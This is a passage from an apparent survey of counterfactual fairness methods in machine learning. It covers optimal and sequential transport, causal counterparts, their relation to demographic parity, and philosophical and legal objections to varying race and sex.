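The user can exempt features, as in path-specific fairness, and these then keep their original values. Plečko and Meinshausen point out that whether a feature should be exempt can depend on the setting. Physical strength might be a fair criterion for a manual job, but not for recruiting students to an athletics programme.

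Yes-or-no features do not give people distinct ranks. Suppose 50% of the men and 40% of the women have some qualification. Of every 100 women, 60 lack it, and ten of those must gain it for the women's counterparts to match the men. The records provide no basis for choosing among the 60, so the method picks the ten at random, and each woman has a one-in-six chance. A woman's counterpart, and possibly the decision about her, can therefore change between runs.

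Plečko and Meinshausen report results for five non-white men aged 30 from the COMPAS data. The method changes their prior offences from 4, 8, 15, 17 and 20 to 3, 5, 9, 13 and 11, so the man with 20 ends up below the man with 17. He is the only one of the five with two juvenile felonies, which the method reduces to none. The order probably reverses because the method ranks his adult record only against those of people with a similar juvenile record, for whom 20 offences is less unusual.

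The method's main purpose is to produce training data for fairer classifiers. On the Adult data, no competing method beat it on both accuracy and the gap between the groups' rates. On COMPAS, one beat it on both by a small margin.

### Sequential transport and the cost of a wrong graph

Sequential transport, by Fernandes Machado and colleagues, estimates essentially the same matching of ranks in a different way. For a numerical feature, it weights records in the person's group by how close the values of the feature's causes are to hers, and records in the other group by how close they are to her counterpart's. It then matches ranks in the weighted data. For a categorical feature, it predicts the probability of each category in the other group, given the counterpart's values for the feature's causes, and draws a category at random with those probabilities.

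The economy with unequal returns to experience shows what the causal order adds. The woman's four years of experience are one standard deviation below the average for women, so her counterpart has seven years, one standard deviation below the average for men. Her £30,000 is two standard deviations above the £24,000 average for women with four years, so her counterpart earns £40,000, two standard deviations above the £34,000 average for men with seven years. This man, found by sequential transport, is her causal counterpart. The table also shows the result if the auditor puts the features in the wrong order.

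| Method | Experience | Income |
|---|---|---|
| True causal model | 7 years | £40,000 |
| Sequential transport, experience first | 7 years | £40,000 |
| Sequential transport, income first | 9.1 years | £44,700 |
| Optimal transport | 8.5 years | £43,600 |

Using the wrong order produces a larger error than using no order. An auditor who is unsure of the graph may therefore do better with plain optimal transport, and can also try both orders to see whether the decision changes.

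Fernandes Machado and colleagues tested wrong graphs on 500 simulated people and found that the counterparts hardly changed. This was an easy test because the two features were independent within each group. Adding an arrow between unrelated features only makes the method condition on irrelevant information, so its results are slightly less precise. Reversing an arrow between related features, as in the table above, can do much more harm.

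De Lara and Ganassali describe a close link between the two kinds of transport. If each feature in the squared distance is weighted far more heavily than the next, the optimal map approaches the one that matches features in that order. An auditor who chooses the transport cost therefore also influences which causal order the map resembles.

An advantage of sequential transport is that one can see how the score changes at each step. In the simulated example where a person's score rises from 18.2% to 61.4%, changing only the group lowers the score by 10.7 percentage points. Moving the first feature then raises it by 15.6 points, and moving the second raises it by another 38.2. (These figures imply that the model penalises the second group, although the paper's formula gives that group a bonus.) An attribute swap includes only the first step, so it would suggest that this person benefits from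 belonging to the first group, whereas the full counterfactual implies the reverse.

The methods can also disagree on real data. The table shows how much the average predicted probability changes, in percentage points, when each method replaces members of the protected group with their counterparts, for classifiers that use the protected attribute.

| Group and prediction | Attribute swap | Optimal transport | Fairadapt | Sequential transport |
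|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women: high income | +5 | +17 | +24 | +29 |
| COMPAS, non-white defendants: reoffending | +2 | −7 | −2 | +2 |

On the Adult data, all the methods imply that the model would rate the women higher if they were men, though by very different amounts. On COMPAS, even the direction differs. Under optimal transport, the model would rate non-white defendants as less risky if they were white, but under sequential transport it would rate them as slightly more risky. Whether an auditor reports discrimination could therefore depend on the method.

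Maps that fully reproduce the other group must agree on the average, so at least two of the three maps in each row are inexact. One possible cause is that the graph lacks an arrow between related features. Another is estimation error, since Fernandes Machado and colleagues warn that their estimates are less reliable for features with more causes. Comparing each set of counterparts with the actual men or white defendants would show which maps fail to reproduce the group, but not whether a map that does reproduce it pairs the right people.

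### Flows for images and other large records

An X-ray has thousands of pixels and no natural order for matching them. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues treat such an image as a single outcome with many dimensions. They use dynamic optimal transport, which gradually moves one distribution into another along the paths of least energy. For squared distance, the final matching is the same as in ordinary optimal transport.

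Their method learns a flow from background noise to the images, rather than matching the groups directly. The noise distribution is fixed, and each combination of causes, such as age, sex and disease, has its own version of the flow. To compute a counterfactual, the method runs the flow for the patient's actual causes backwards to recover the noise, which is Pearl's abduction step. It then runs the flow for the altered causes forwards from that noise, which is his prediction step.

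The identifiability result assumes no hidden common causes, a chosen noise distribution with as many dimensions as the outcome, and outcomes spread smoothly over a bounded, convex region. Under these conditions, each combination of causes has exactly one optimal flow from the noise to the images. All models of this type that fit the data therefore give the same counterfactual. Uniqueness again depends on assuming that the mechanism is an optimal transport map from the noise, which the images cannot confirm.

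Because every group's flow starts from the same noise, this approach avoids the inconsistency of the clock example. But it requires choosing a noise distribution. De Lara and Ganassali show that with two or more features, the counterparts can depend on this choice, and that they generally differ from those of a direct optimal map between the groups.

The combined map from one group to another need not preserve order in the multi-dimensional sense, although De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also state that it does. Each flow can turn the arrow between two people by up to 90 degrees, so running one flow backwards and another forwards can turn it by more than 90. A unique counterfactual can therefore still reverse the difference between two people, which weakens their suggestion that such maps protect fairness by preventing rank reversals.

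The researchers tested the method on points from ellipses, where the correct counterfactuals are the other points on the same ellipse. In the version without hidden common causes, an earlier method had an average error of 607%. With 50 computing steps, the new flows had an error of 0.76%, but ordinary flows without optimal transport also did well, at 2.30%. With only two steps, the errors were 1.06% and 33.6%, so the main benefit of optimal transport in this test was speed.

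They then changed the recorded race of patients in a large set of chest X-rays and checked whether a separate classifier could recognise the new race in the altered images as well as it recognises race in real ones. Its accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, differed between altered and real images by 0.05 percentage points, compared with 8.64 for an earlier method. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues caution that such checks do not establish causal validity, because an altered image can look like an X-ray of a patient of another race without showing how this patient's X-ray would have looked. When they changed disease instead of race, the version with optimal transport did worse than ordinary flows, which they attribute either to hidden common causes or to a poor approximation of the optimal map.

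## What counterfactual tests imply about equal selection rates

Two transport maps can put different women in the flipset. But if both maps reproduce the men's distribution exactly, the number of women who do better than their male counterparts minus the number who do worse is the same under both. In *FlipTest*, Black and colleagues prove a special case, that the two groups of women are equal in size exactly when the classifier satisfies demographic parity.

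The proof takes a few lines. Suppose an employer hires a share p of the women and a share q of the men, and let b be the share of women for whom the classifier would hire both the woman and her counterpart. The counterparts have the same distribution as the men, so the classifier hires a share q of them too. Out of n women,

|F⁺| / n = p − b
|F⁻| / n = q − b

where F⁺ contains the women who do better than their counterparts and F⁻ those who do worse. Subtracting gives (|F⁺| − |F⁻|) / n = p − q, which is zero exactly when the rates are equal.

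An auditor can use this equation to check a map. In FlipTest's hiring experiment, the classifier hired 30% of women and 27% of men, a difference of three percentage points, but the two parts of the flipset differ by five points. The classifier therefore hired only about 25% of the women's mapped counterparts, compared with 27% of the actual men, so the map did not reproduce the group of men exactly. The reverse map, from men to women, gives a difference of 3.0 points, which matches the difference between the actual rates.

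The hiring rates do not determine b. With rates of 30% and 27%, b can be anything from 0% to 27%, so the flipset can contain anywhere from 3% to 57% of the women. FlipTest found 19%. From the rates alone, an auditor would know that at least 3% flip under any exact map, but the rest of the finding depends on how the map pairs people. If both rates were 50%, the flipset could contain anywhere from none to all of the women.

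### When fairness to each pair guarantees equal rates

De Lara and colleagues turn the test into a requirement by defining a classifier as fair under a coupling if it treats everyone the same as their counterparts. The flipset is then empty, so p and q both equal b, and demographic parity follows. The result holds for every coupling that reproduces both groups, and for numerical scores as well as decisions. If the rates differ, the classifier is therefore unfair under every such coupling.

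Causal counterfactual fairness also implies demographic parity if no feature causes the protected attribute and no hidden factor influences both the attribute and the features. The women's causal counterparts then have the same distribution as the actual men, so the same argument applies. This holds even if the causal model is wrong about individuals, as long as it meets these conditions and reproduces each group's distribution. When the conditions don't hold, a classifier can satisfy causal counterfactual fairness but not demographic parity, as in Rho and colleagues' analysis of COMPAS.

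Neither implication works in reverse. In an example adapted from De Lara and colleagues, a man's score is U and a woman's is 1 − U, where U is a background factor spread evenly between 0 and 1. Men and women have the same distribution of scores, so an employer who hires everyone above 0.5 hires half of each group. But a woman who scored 0.8 would have scored 0.2 as a man, and in general changing anyone's sex would reverse the decision. Optimal transport would match her with a man who also scored 0.8 and find no reversals, so in this case the transport test reveals no more than a comparison of rates.

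### A matching that clears any classifier with equal rates

Suppose a lender approves 40 of 100 men based on their finances, and 40 of 100 women by lottery. An auditor could randomly pair approved women with approved men, and refused women with refused men. This coupling reproduces both groups, and no one's decision differs from their counterpart's, even though the lender ignores the women's finances.

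De Lara and colleagues prove that such a coupling exists for every classifier with demographic parity, and Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. De Lara and colleagues warn that a company could use such a coupling to pass off a discriminatory classifier as fair. They argue that anyone who runs a transport test must be able to justify the coupling, unless legal experts have prescribed it.

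Fixing the cost function before looking at any decisions prevents an auditor from tailoring the coupling to them. An auditor who tries ten cost functions and reports only the one that gives the smallest flipset can still tailor the coupling to some extent.

### Whether the two criteria are the same

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, use a similar construction with causal models. They start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and treat its output as an estimate of a latent variable, a hidden characteristic of the person. A second predictor then returns this latent variable. Because of demographic parity, the latent variable has the same distribution in every group, as models for counterfactual fairness usually require. Changing someone's race doesn't affect the second predictor, so it is counterfactually fair in this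 model. They also prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity when the latent variables are independent of the protected attribute, and conclude that the two criteria are basically equivalent.

The comparison covers six ways of predicting law students' first-year grades. Two are simple adjustments to existing predictions. One measures how many standard deviations a student's predicted grade is above or below her group's average, then gives her the grade that is equally far above or below the average for the whole population. The other gives her the grade that has the same relative rank in the whole population as her prediction has in her group. The groups are the four combinations of race and sex. A low p-value means that predictions clearly differ between groups.

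| Method | Error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.881 | below 0.001 |
| Full model without race and sex | 0.933 | below 0.001 |
| Estimated knowledge (Level 2) | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Unexplained parts of scores (Level 3) | 0.908 | below 0.001 |
| Adjustment by standard deviations | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Adjustment by ranks | 0.921 | 0.998 |

The simple adjustments remove the detectable difference between groups, with less error than the Level 2 causal method. The Level 3 result shows that its causal equations are wrong. Kusner and colleagues pointed out in an appendix that such equations imply demographic parity, which can be tested against data, and here the data contradict it. Comparing group rates is therefore an easy check on a causal model, although a model that passes may still give wrong individual counterfactuals.

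In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) rejects the claim that the two criteria are equivalent. Silva, who helped introduce counterfactual fairness, objects that calling a predictor's output a latent variable does not make it a cause of anything.

Silva's counterexample uses normally distributed scores. Suppose women average 60 and men 70, both with a standard deviation of 10. A predictor that reports how many standard deviations someone's score is above or below their own group's average satisfies demographic parity. A woman who scored 70 gets a prediction of 1. Her prediction had she been a man depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores people would have as women and as men. If ρ is 1, she would have scored 80 and the prediction would still be 1. If ρ is 0.5, her score would have been 75 and her prediction 0.5, on average. If ρ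 is −1, she would have scored 60, with a prediction of −1. No data can show which value of ρ is right, as with De Lara's rank-preserving and rank-reversing models.

Demographic parity leads to counterfactual fairness in some models. If sex adds a constant to everyone's score and leaves the background factor unchanged, any linear predictor with demographic parity depends only on the background factor. Silva stresses that this result depends on the causal assumption, and that no experiment could confirm that assumption.

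Counterfactual fairness also does not always imply demographic parity. In the Adult data, for example, a predictor that used only age would be counterfactually fair with respect to sex, but its predictions would differ between men and women because the women in the sample are younger.

Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they are free to choose the causal model, and cite earlier work by Nilforoshan and colleagues showing that demographic parity is not enough for counterfactual fairness once the model is given. Their theorem is correct when the model can be chosen freely, but it is better read as a warning than as an equivalence, because someone who can invent the causal model after seeing the predictions can certify any predictor with equal selection rates as fair. Silva notes that an adversary can also choose a model that fits the data equally well but makes the same predictor unfair.

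This also explains a result that puzzled Rosenblatt and Witter. Among 40 black men, the simple adjustments kept the full model's ranking, but the causal methods changed it a great deal, even though both kinds of method were fair under the same definitions. The results differ because each method is fair relative to a different causal model. Silva adds that the full model's ranking is a poor standard, because the data are so noisy that this ranking differs greatly from the ranking by actual grades.

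### Who gets into the data

Causal fairness implies equal selection rates only if no hidden factor connects group and features. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, show that this condition can hold in the population but fail in the data, because people do not enter a dataset at random. For example, sex is close to random at birth, so the condition seems to hold for it in the population, but some men who applied to law school might never have applied if they had been born female.

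Suppose half of 100 men and half of 100 women have high exam scores, and sex has no effect on anyone's score. All the men apply to a law school, but only the high-scoring women do, because the others were discouraged. The school admits every applicant with a high score. No applicant's score would have been different if they had been the other sex, so the rule is counterfactually fair. Yet the school admits all the female applicants and half the male ones. A transport map has to match half of these women with low-scoring men, and an auditor relying on it would wrongly conclude that the school discriminates against men.

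Fawkes and colleagues show that for selection to be harmless, each person's chance of entering the data, divided by the average chance in their group, must be the same as it would be if they belonged to the other group. In the example, a high-scoring woman is certain to apply, which is twice the average chance for women, so her ratio is 2. As a man she would also be certain to apply, but that is the average chance for men, so her ratio would be 1.

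They use this condition to rule out the usual causal models for the Adult data. Women's overall chance of appearing in those data is 0.475 times men's. Under the condition, no woman's chance could exceed 0.475, because her chance as a man could not exceed 1. But the dataset includes everyone in the census records who meets fixed criteria, such as positive working hours, so a woman who meets them is certain to be included. The correct counterfactuals for sex therefore cannot come from any model in which the background factors are independent of one another and nothing causes sex.

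A predictor that is fair under such a model still satisfies demographic parity in the data, and Fawkes and colleagues argue that it often achieves nothing more. They imagine a law-school applicant with a disability that halves the time she can study. Anyone who applies despite it is probably exceptional, but a model fitted to applicants treats her as average for someone without the disability.

Silva replies that a counterfactually fair predictor can recognise her talent. If the disability can only lower scores, and the prediction rises with the scores a person would have with and without it, she will do at least as well as a non-disabled applicant with the same recorded score. That is true, but she may do no better. If selection leaves disabled and non-disabled applicants with the same average score, a model fitted to them may find that the disability has no effect, and then she gets no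 credit for overcoming it. Silva agrees that selection is an important problem and recommends the paper.

### Equal predictions at equal ability

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, from May 2026, establishes an equivalence with a stricter form of parity. It considers students whose coursework depends on their gender, their ability and random disturbances, such as a neighbour who distracts them from homework. Pearl's method would keep the distracting neighbour when computing what a girl's record would have been had she been a boy. The paper instead resamples the noise, keeping her ability but drawing new disturbances.

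Her counterpart is then a random boy of the same ability. Counterfactual fairness becomes demographic parity at each level of ability, which means that predictions for boys and girls of the same ability must have the same distribution. The proof assumes that ability is independent of gender and that the record determines ability exactly. Under these assumptions, parity at every level implies parity overall, but the converse is false.

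Resampling makes the criterion easier to check because the auditor no longer has to pair individuals. It also makes the test less individual, since new disturbances can change the girl's prediction even if her gender is left unchanged. If the two distributions match, the criterion therefore cannot detect a classifier that rewards lucky girls and unlucky boys of the same ability.

The paper's method for adjusting predictions compares students within bands of similar ability. Narrower bands contain more similar students but fewer of them. With the best band width, the remaining unfairness is very likely to be below a constant times (log n / n)^(1/3) for n students, so halving this bound requires somewhat more than eight times as much data. The paper also proves that no method can estimate the best fair predictor with a squared error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/3).

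The guarantee is weak at realistic sample sizes. For two groups, predictions between −1 and 1 and a smoothness constant of 1, the bound falls below the largest possible unfairness only with about 2.6 million students or more, while the law-school data have about 21,000. If full adjustment reduces accuracy too much, a developer can average the original and adjusted predictions. In theory, this leaves a quarter of the unfairness and adds a quarter of the squared error that full adjustment would.

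In a synthetic test, one feature rose with ability in one group and fell with it in the other. A method that equalised only the overall distributions achieved demographic parity but left a quarter of the original unfairness at given levels of ability. The new method also removed this remaining unfairness, but its error was 18% larger.

Another experiment on the law-school data estimated ability with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that summarises each record in a few hidden variables. The new method reduced unfairness at given levels of estimated ability to 20% of its original value, but left 77% of the overall gap between black and white students. The method aimed at overall parity nearly closed that gap, but made unfairness at given levels of estimated ability 16.6 times as large. The likely reason is that the estimate of ability was related to race, contrary to the new method's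 assumption. An auditor who accepted the estimate would regard most of the gap as a difference in ability.

### Training a classifier to treat counterparts alike

De Lara and colleagues also use transport counterparts to train fairer models. Their method minimises

average prediction error + λ × average of (h(x, a) − h(x′, a′))²

where h is the model's output, x and a are a person's features and group, and x′ and a′ are those of a counterpart. A larger λ puts more weight on treating counterparts alike. Russell and colleagues had used a similar penalty with causal counterfactuals.

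De Lara and colleagues tested the transport version on four datasets. The two yes-or-no tasks were to predict high income in the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute, and reoffending in COMPAS, with race. The two numerical tasks were to predict law students' grades, again with race, and violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities, divided by whether at least half the residents were black. For the yes-or-no tasks, they counted a person as fairly treated if at least 90% of their counterparts, by weight, got the same prediction. For the numerical tasks, they allowed the predictions to differ slightly.

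As λ rose, the models treated more people like their counterparts and became less accurate. The gap between the groups also generally narrowed, as the theory predicts. A method by Zafar and colleagues, designed for group fairness, usually reached the same level of demographic parity with a smaller loss of accuracy, but did worse on the counterfactual measure. This is expected, because a model that satisfies demographic parity does not have to treat each pair alike, and so can be more accurate. The counterfactual measure also favours the new method because the researchers built the counterparts for training and testing in the same way.

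The law-school data were an exception because the group-fairness method did about as well on both measures. De Lara and colleagues suspect that the methods differ little here because the models are linear and have so few features. A more specific explanation is that the transport map for these data is close to a constant shift, so a linear model's prediction changes by nearly the same amount for every pair. If the groups' average predictions are equal, the predictions within each pair are then nearly equal too.

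In their last experiment, training on transport counterparts reduced differences between causal counterparts by almost exactly as much. The same explanation fits this result, because the causal map for these data is also a shift.

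## Whether race and gender can be varied at all

No dataset contains the exam score a woman would have had as a man. Researchers disagree about how to estimate that score, and some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that there is anything to estimate, because "as a man" may not describe a definite alternative.

### What would have to change

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, use the example of Nora, an applicant whom a university rejected. Would it have admitted her had she not been Latina? To answer, one must decide which facts about Nora to keep, change her race and work out what follows. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that this requires a theory of what race is, and that each of the main theories causes trouble:

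- Biological essentialism divides people into a few natural kinds with inherited traits. Race would then be a trait one could in principle change, but the theory is scientifically outdated.
- Racial scepticism holds that races do not exist, so there is nothing to change.
- Social constructivism holds that history and power created racial categories. Kasirzadeh and Smart emphasise a version that keeps the concept of race in order to fight injustice, and doubt that one can vary race in a model apart from that purpose.

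They conclude that counterfactual fairness may be workable only on the first theory. Their weakest step is rejecting constructivism. Citizenship is also a product of law and history, yet "had she been a citizen, she could have voted" is clear. Race has no equivalent of naturalisation, so it is harder to say what else about Nora would have been different, but that makes the question vague rather than incoherent.

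Kasirzadeh and Smart also treat counterfactual fairness as changing only the protected attribute, although the definition by Kusner and colleagues lets every feature that race affects change too. It is still open to question how anyone knows which features race affects.

Their second argument concerns similarity between possible worlds. Lewis proposed rules for ranking worlds, such as avoiding widespread violations of natural law and matching the actual course of events as far as possible. These rules help decide whether a window would have broken if nobody had thrown a rock. They do not settle whether Nora, in the closest world where she is white, went to the same school or to one more typical of white applicants, and the university might admit her in one of these worlds and reject her in the other. A causal model uses arrows instead of a ranking, but Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that whoever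 draws the arrows does so from a particular social standpoint.

They do not recommend a ban. They want designers to state which theory of race they adopt and whom they consulted about it, what they count as similar and whether that choice is socially defensible, what a single coded variable leaves out, and whether their definition could do harm. They also want designers to check whether the answer changes when they switch from similarity to a causal model. It does in the loan example, where the refused woman is still refused if only her sex is changed, but is approved under the causal model.

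### Parts of a category and effects of it

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object to causal graphs with arrows from sex to features such as career aims and choice of university department. They argue that many such features are part of what sex is as a social status, rather than effects of sex.

Causing something is different from constituting it. A thrown rock causes a window to break, and the throw and the break are separate events. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms constitute a water molecule rather than cause it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this distinction to religion. A causal graph with an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" implies that one could cut the arrow, send all Catholics to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, and leave Catholicism otherwise unchanged. Pearl's interventions depend on this assumption, called modularity,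 that one can replace any equation in a causal model without altering the others.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main case is the Berkeley admissions data, which Kusner and colleagues also discuss. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments. Pearl's graph has one arrow from sex to admission and another route through choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that maths is "a male-y thing": more men than women apply to study it, and people associate it with men. In their view, this pattern is part of the social meaning of sex, so there is no separate "sex-on-its-own" to cause it.

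Invented figures make the consequences easier to see. Suppose maths admits 60% of its applicants and history 30%, whatever their sex.

| | Apply to maths | Apply to history | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 80 | 20 | 54 |
| 100 women | 20 | 80 | 36 |

In the usual causal analysis, sex has no direct effect on admission, and the whole 18-point gap comes from choice of department. A university that regards this choice as the applicant's own would conclude that it does not discriminate. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, the absence of a direct effect still correctly describes how each department treats its applicants, but it does not show that sex played no part in the outcome. The gap does not prove discrimination either, since Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that acting on sex is not always wrong. The university would have to defend offering fewer places per applicant in the subjects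 towards which society steers women. It could not settle whether it discriminates by calculating how women would fare if they applied to maths as often as men, because maths and sex would both mean something different in a society where they did.

They support this view with an example about earlobes. Someone who rejects applicants for having attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but nobody needs a law against it. Rejecting women is a special kind of wrong because being a woman affects how people are treated in many parts of life. A test that separates sex from those effects therefore leaves out what made the discrimination worth testing for.

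The argument has less force against counterfactuals about one person. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass without changing Catholicism, and one more woman in the maths department would not change what people think of maths. Counterfactual fairness alters one person at a time and can leave the rest of society as it is. But the modeller must still decide which features should change along with the person's sex, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann offer no method for telling features that are part of what sex is from features that are effects of it. Two auditors who accepted their argument could still classify choice of department differently.

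### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

Statisticians have long worried about race and sex for a different reason. Their slogan is "no causation without manipulation", and an experimenter cannot assign a race the way they can assign a drug. *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) proposes studying perceptions of a trait instead of the trait itself. This also helps with a second problem, which is that almost everything in a person's record comes after their race is fixed, so holding the record constant can remove part of the effect one wants to measure. Greiner's blog post *Timing Is Everything* treats the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the trait as the start of treatment. Whatever happened earlier is then background that a study can legitimately hold constant.

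Résumé experiments follow this pattern. In the best-known one, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, according to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025). The experimenters chose the names using birth certificates and a survey. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, for example, because survey respondents did not perceive these names as African American, although the birth certificates showed that they were disproportionately given to African American children.

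The closest thing a classifier has to a perception is its input. An auditor can change a recorded race or a name in that input, so for attribute swaps, Greiner and Rubin's reply fully answers the worry about manipulation. But it doesn't help with proxies. Weinberger (2023) points out in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that an employer's perception of an applicant's race cannot explain why earlier discrimination left her with fewer qualifications.

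Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, also deny that perceived race is easy to isolate. Studies have found that names typical of black Americans prompt beliefs about social class and criminal records. Suppose a prosecutor reads the files of a black man and a white man, both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the white man's presence there surprising but not the black man's, so matching the files on location can introduce another difference between them.

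Gaebler and colleagues found in a 2022 study that prosecutors charged black and white arrestees with similar files at similar rates, and took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that one must first decide whether people with equal files deserve equal treatment. If police arrest black people more readily, the same number of past arrests may be weaker evidence of a black man's conduct than of a white man's. They want researchers to defend their choice of what to hold equal as a moral judgement, but do not oppose such studies.

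### Elements and signals

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, break race into elements, some of which researchers can vary. They recommend two designs. One exposes decision-makers to a racial cue, such as a name. The other compares members of the same group who differ in one changeable element.

The elements of race can matter differently from place to place. Wasow and Sen's 2025 lecture slides, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, cite research in which skin tone explained more economic variation than racial category did in Haiti, but less in Guatemala. Wasow and Sen call the bundle-of-sticks approach a "partial solution" to the problem of manipulation, which is fair, because an experiment on surnames measures the effect of surnames, and someone still has to explain what that reveals about race.

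Weinberger argues that a name is useful in an experiment because it signals race, not because it is part of race. The experimenter replaces a name typical of black applicants with one typical of white applicants. Weinberger compares this to testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but an experimenter can change the label and see what buyers offer. The value people place on originals is a social convention, yet being an original is not the same as having the label. Race can likewise be a social construct without being identical to the signals by which people recognise it.

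Weinberger accepts that the method has limits. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a version in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, with the same words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. This does not rule out an effect of Clinton's gender, because a smile means something different on a man. The actor could smile less, but then his other gestures would also need adjusting, and there might be no end to the adjustments. Weinberger argues that the question of whether Clinton's gender made a difference then no longer has a clear causal meaning. A tabular classifier takes a fixed set of features, so only a limited number can be adjusted, but the auditor still has to decide which ones to change.

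Weinberger also argues that the law needs causal claims about race. Employers may generally reject someone out of personal dislike. If changing an applicant's race meant changing everything about her, nobody could distinguish racial discrimination from dislike of that particular person.

Pearl would not require that a cause be feasible to manipulate. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) gives the example of the moon, whose gravity causes the tides although nobody can move it. This answers the claim that a cause must be manipulable, but not the objection about what constitutes race and gender. Kohler-Hausmann herself says in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that the problem with the causal model of discrimination is not the practical limits of manipulation.

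### Restatements from 2025 and 2026

Mossé and colleagues try to keep both the causal model and the view that names and schooling partly constitute race. They describe a bird that pecks at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, it does so because the object is crimson and also because it is red. These explanations are compatible because red is a more general description of crimson. A single causal model with red and crimson as separate variables would violate modularity, since one cannot change an object from red to blue while keeping it crimson. They therefore use two models, one detailed and one general, with a rule that translates between them. Race belongs in the general model and its constituents in the detailed one, so modularity has to hold only within each model.

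The translation is straightforward if every way of changing the details has the same general effect. For the bird, every shade of blue has the same effect. On a résumé, changing "Greg" to "Jamal" and changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically black university, both alter the applicant's likely race, but employers may respond to them differently. Someone must then decide how much weight to give each change, and Mossé and colleagues accept that this is partly a moral decision. They show that causal models can represent a socially constructed category, but they don't show that there is only one correct way to vary it.

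Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, rejects an assumption that both sides often share, that a causal effect of race must hold everything else equal. Let y(z, v) be a decision-maker's response to a file with race z and other features v. Leavitt defines a family of effects with two extremes:

all-else-equal effect = Σᵥ [ y(1, v) − y(0, v) ] ρ(v)
within-race effect = Σᵥ y(1, v) q₁(v) − Σᵥ y(0, v) q₀(v)

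The all-else-equal effect uses the same weights ρ for both races, while the within-group effect weights each race's files by the features typical of that race, q₁ or q₀. With several decision-makers, each effect is an average over them. In the invented admissions data, the all-else-equal effect of sex is zero and the within-group effect is 36% − 54%, or −18 points. Both effects are causal because they describe how the university responds to different files, and neither requires imagining a particular woman as a man.

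The choice can change a study's conclusion. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning and found that Hispanic voters favoured a Hispanic candidate under the within-race effect but showed no detectable preference under the all-else-equal effect. A study can also combine the two approaches. One on police violence could hold constant whether a civilian openly carries a weapon, which may justify force, and let clothing and neighbourhood vary with race.

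Leavitt's argument requires a way to classify people as black or white without first looking at their other features, and he uses actual or presumed descent. Some of the theories that Mossé and colleagues discuss hold that a person's race depends partly on their social position. On those theories, not every race can be combined with every set of features.

### The but-for test

US employment law relies on this kind of counterfactual. Title VII forbids employers to act against someone "because of" sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court interpreted this phrase to include a but-for test, in which courts "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted by Mossé and colleagues). The employer had fired a man for being gay. The majority held that this was sex discrimination, because the employer would not have fired a woman who was attracted to men. The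 dissenters replied that the right comparison was a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

Both sides changed only one thing, but they described the man differently.

| Description of the employee | After changing only his sex | Employer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Man, attracted to men | Woman, attracted to men | Keeps her |
| Man, attracted to his own sex | Woman, attracted to her own sex | Fires her |

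The same ambiguity affects an attribute swap. Swapping an employee's sex reveals discrimination if the database records which sex each employee is attracted to, but not if it records whether each employee is gay, even though the employer and its rule are the same. "Change one thing" has a definite meaning only after someone has decided which attributes count as separate. Title VII also covers cases where sex was "a motivating factor" alongside others, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note in their 2020 paper, so the but-for test is not the statute's only standard.

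### The objection applied to the three constructions

The objection affects nearest counterfactuals least, because describing how a program responds to its inputs usually requires no theory of race. An explanation that mentions a protected attribute is still true of the program, but it depends on how the person's attributes are coded. Under the first description in the table, changing only the man's sex would save his job, so his nearest counterfactual might be a woman. Under the second, he would have to be straight to keep it. The objection applies in full only if someone reads the result as describing the life he would have led as a woman.

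This problem affects causal counterfactuals most, because they are meant to describe what the person would have been like. Suppose five of 100 men and 95 of 100 women are attracted to men. In one causal model, being gay is a background factor that stays the same when sex changes, so the gay man becomes a gay woman and still loses his job. In another, people vary in how strongly they are disposed towards men, and the level needed for attraction is lower for women than for men. The five gay men have the strongest disposition, so as women they would be attracted to men and would keep their jobs. Both models fit the data exactly. To choose between them, a court would have to decide what changing a person's sex involves, which is what the justices disagreed about.

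Transport matching avoids part of the problem. It compares the classifier's decisions about actual men and actual women, and those decisions are facts even if "had she been a man" means nothing. The average result also has a causal reading. Leavitt does not discuss transport, but if each group's files are weighted as they occur in the data, the within-group effect on a classifier is the difference between the groups' selection rates. Any map that reproduces both groups exactly gives the same difference. The objection therefore does not apply to this average, but an auditor could calculate it without matching anybody.

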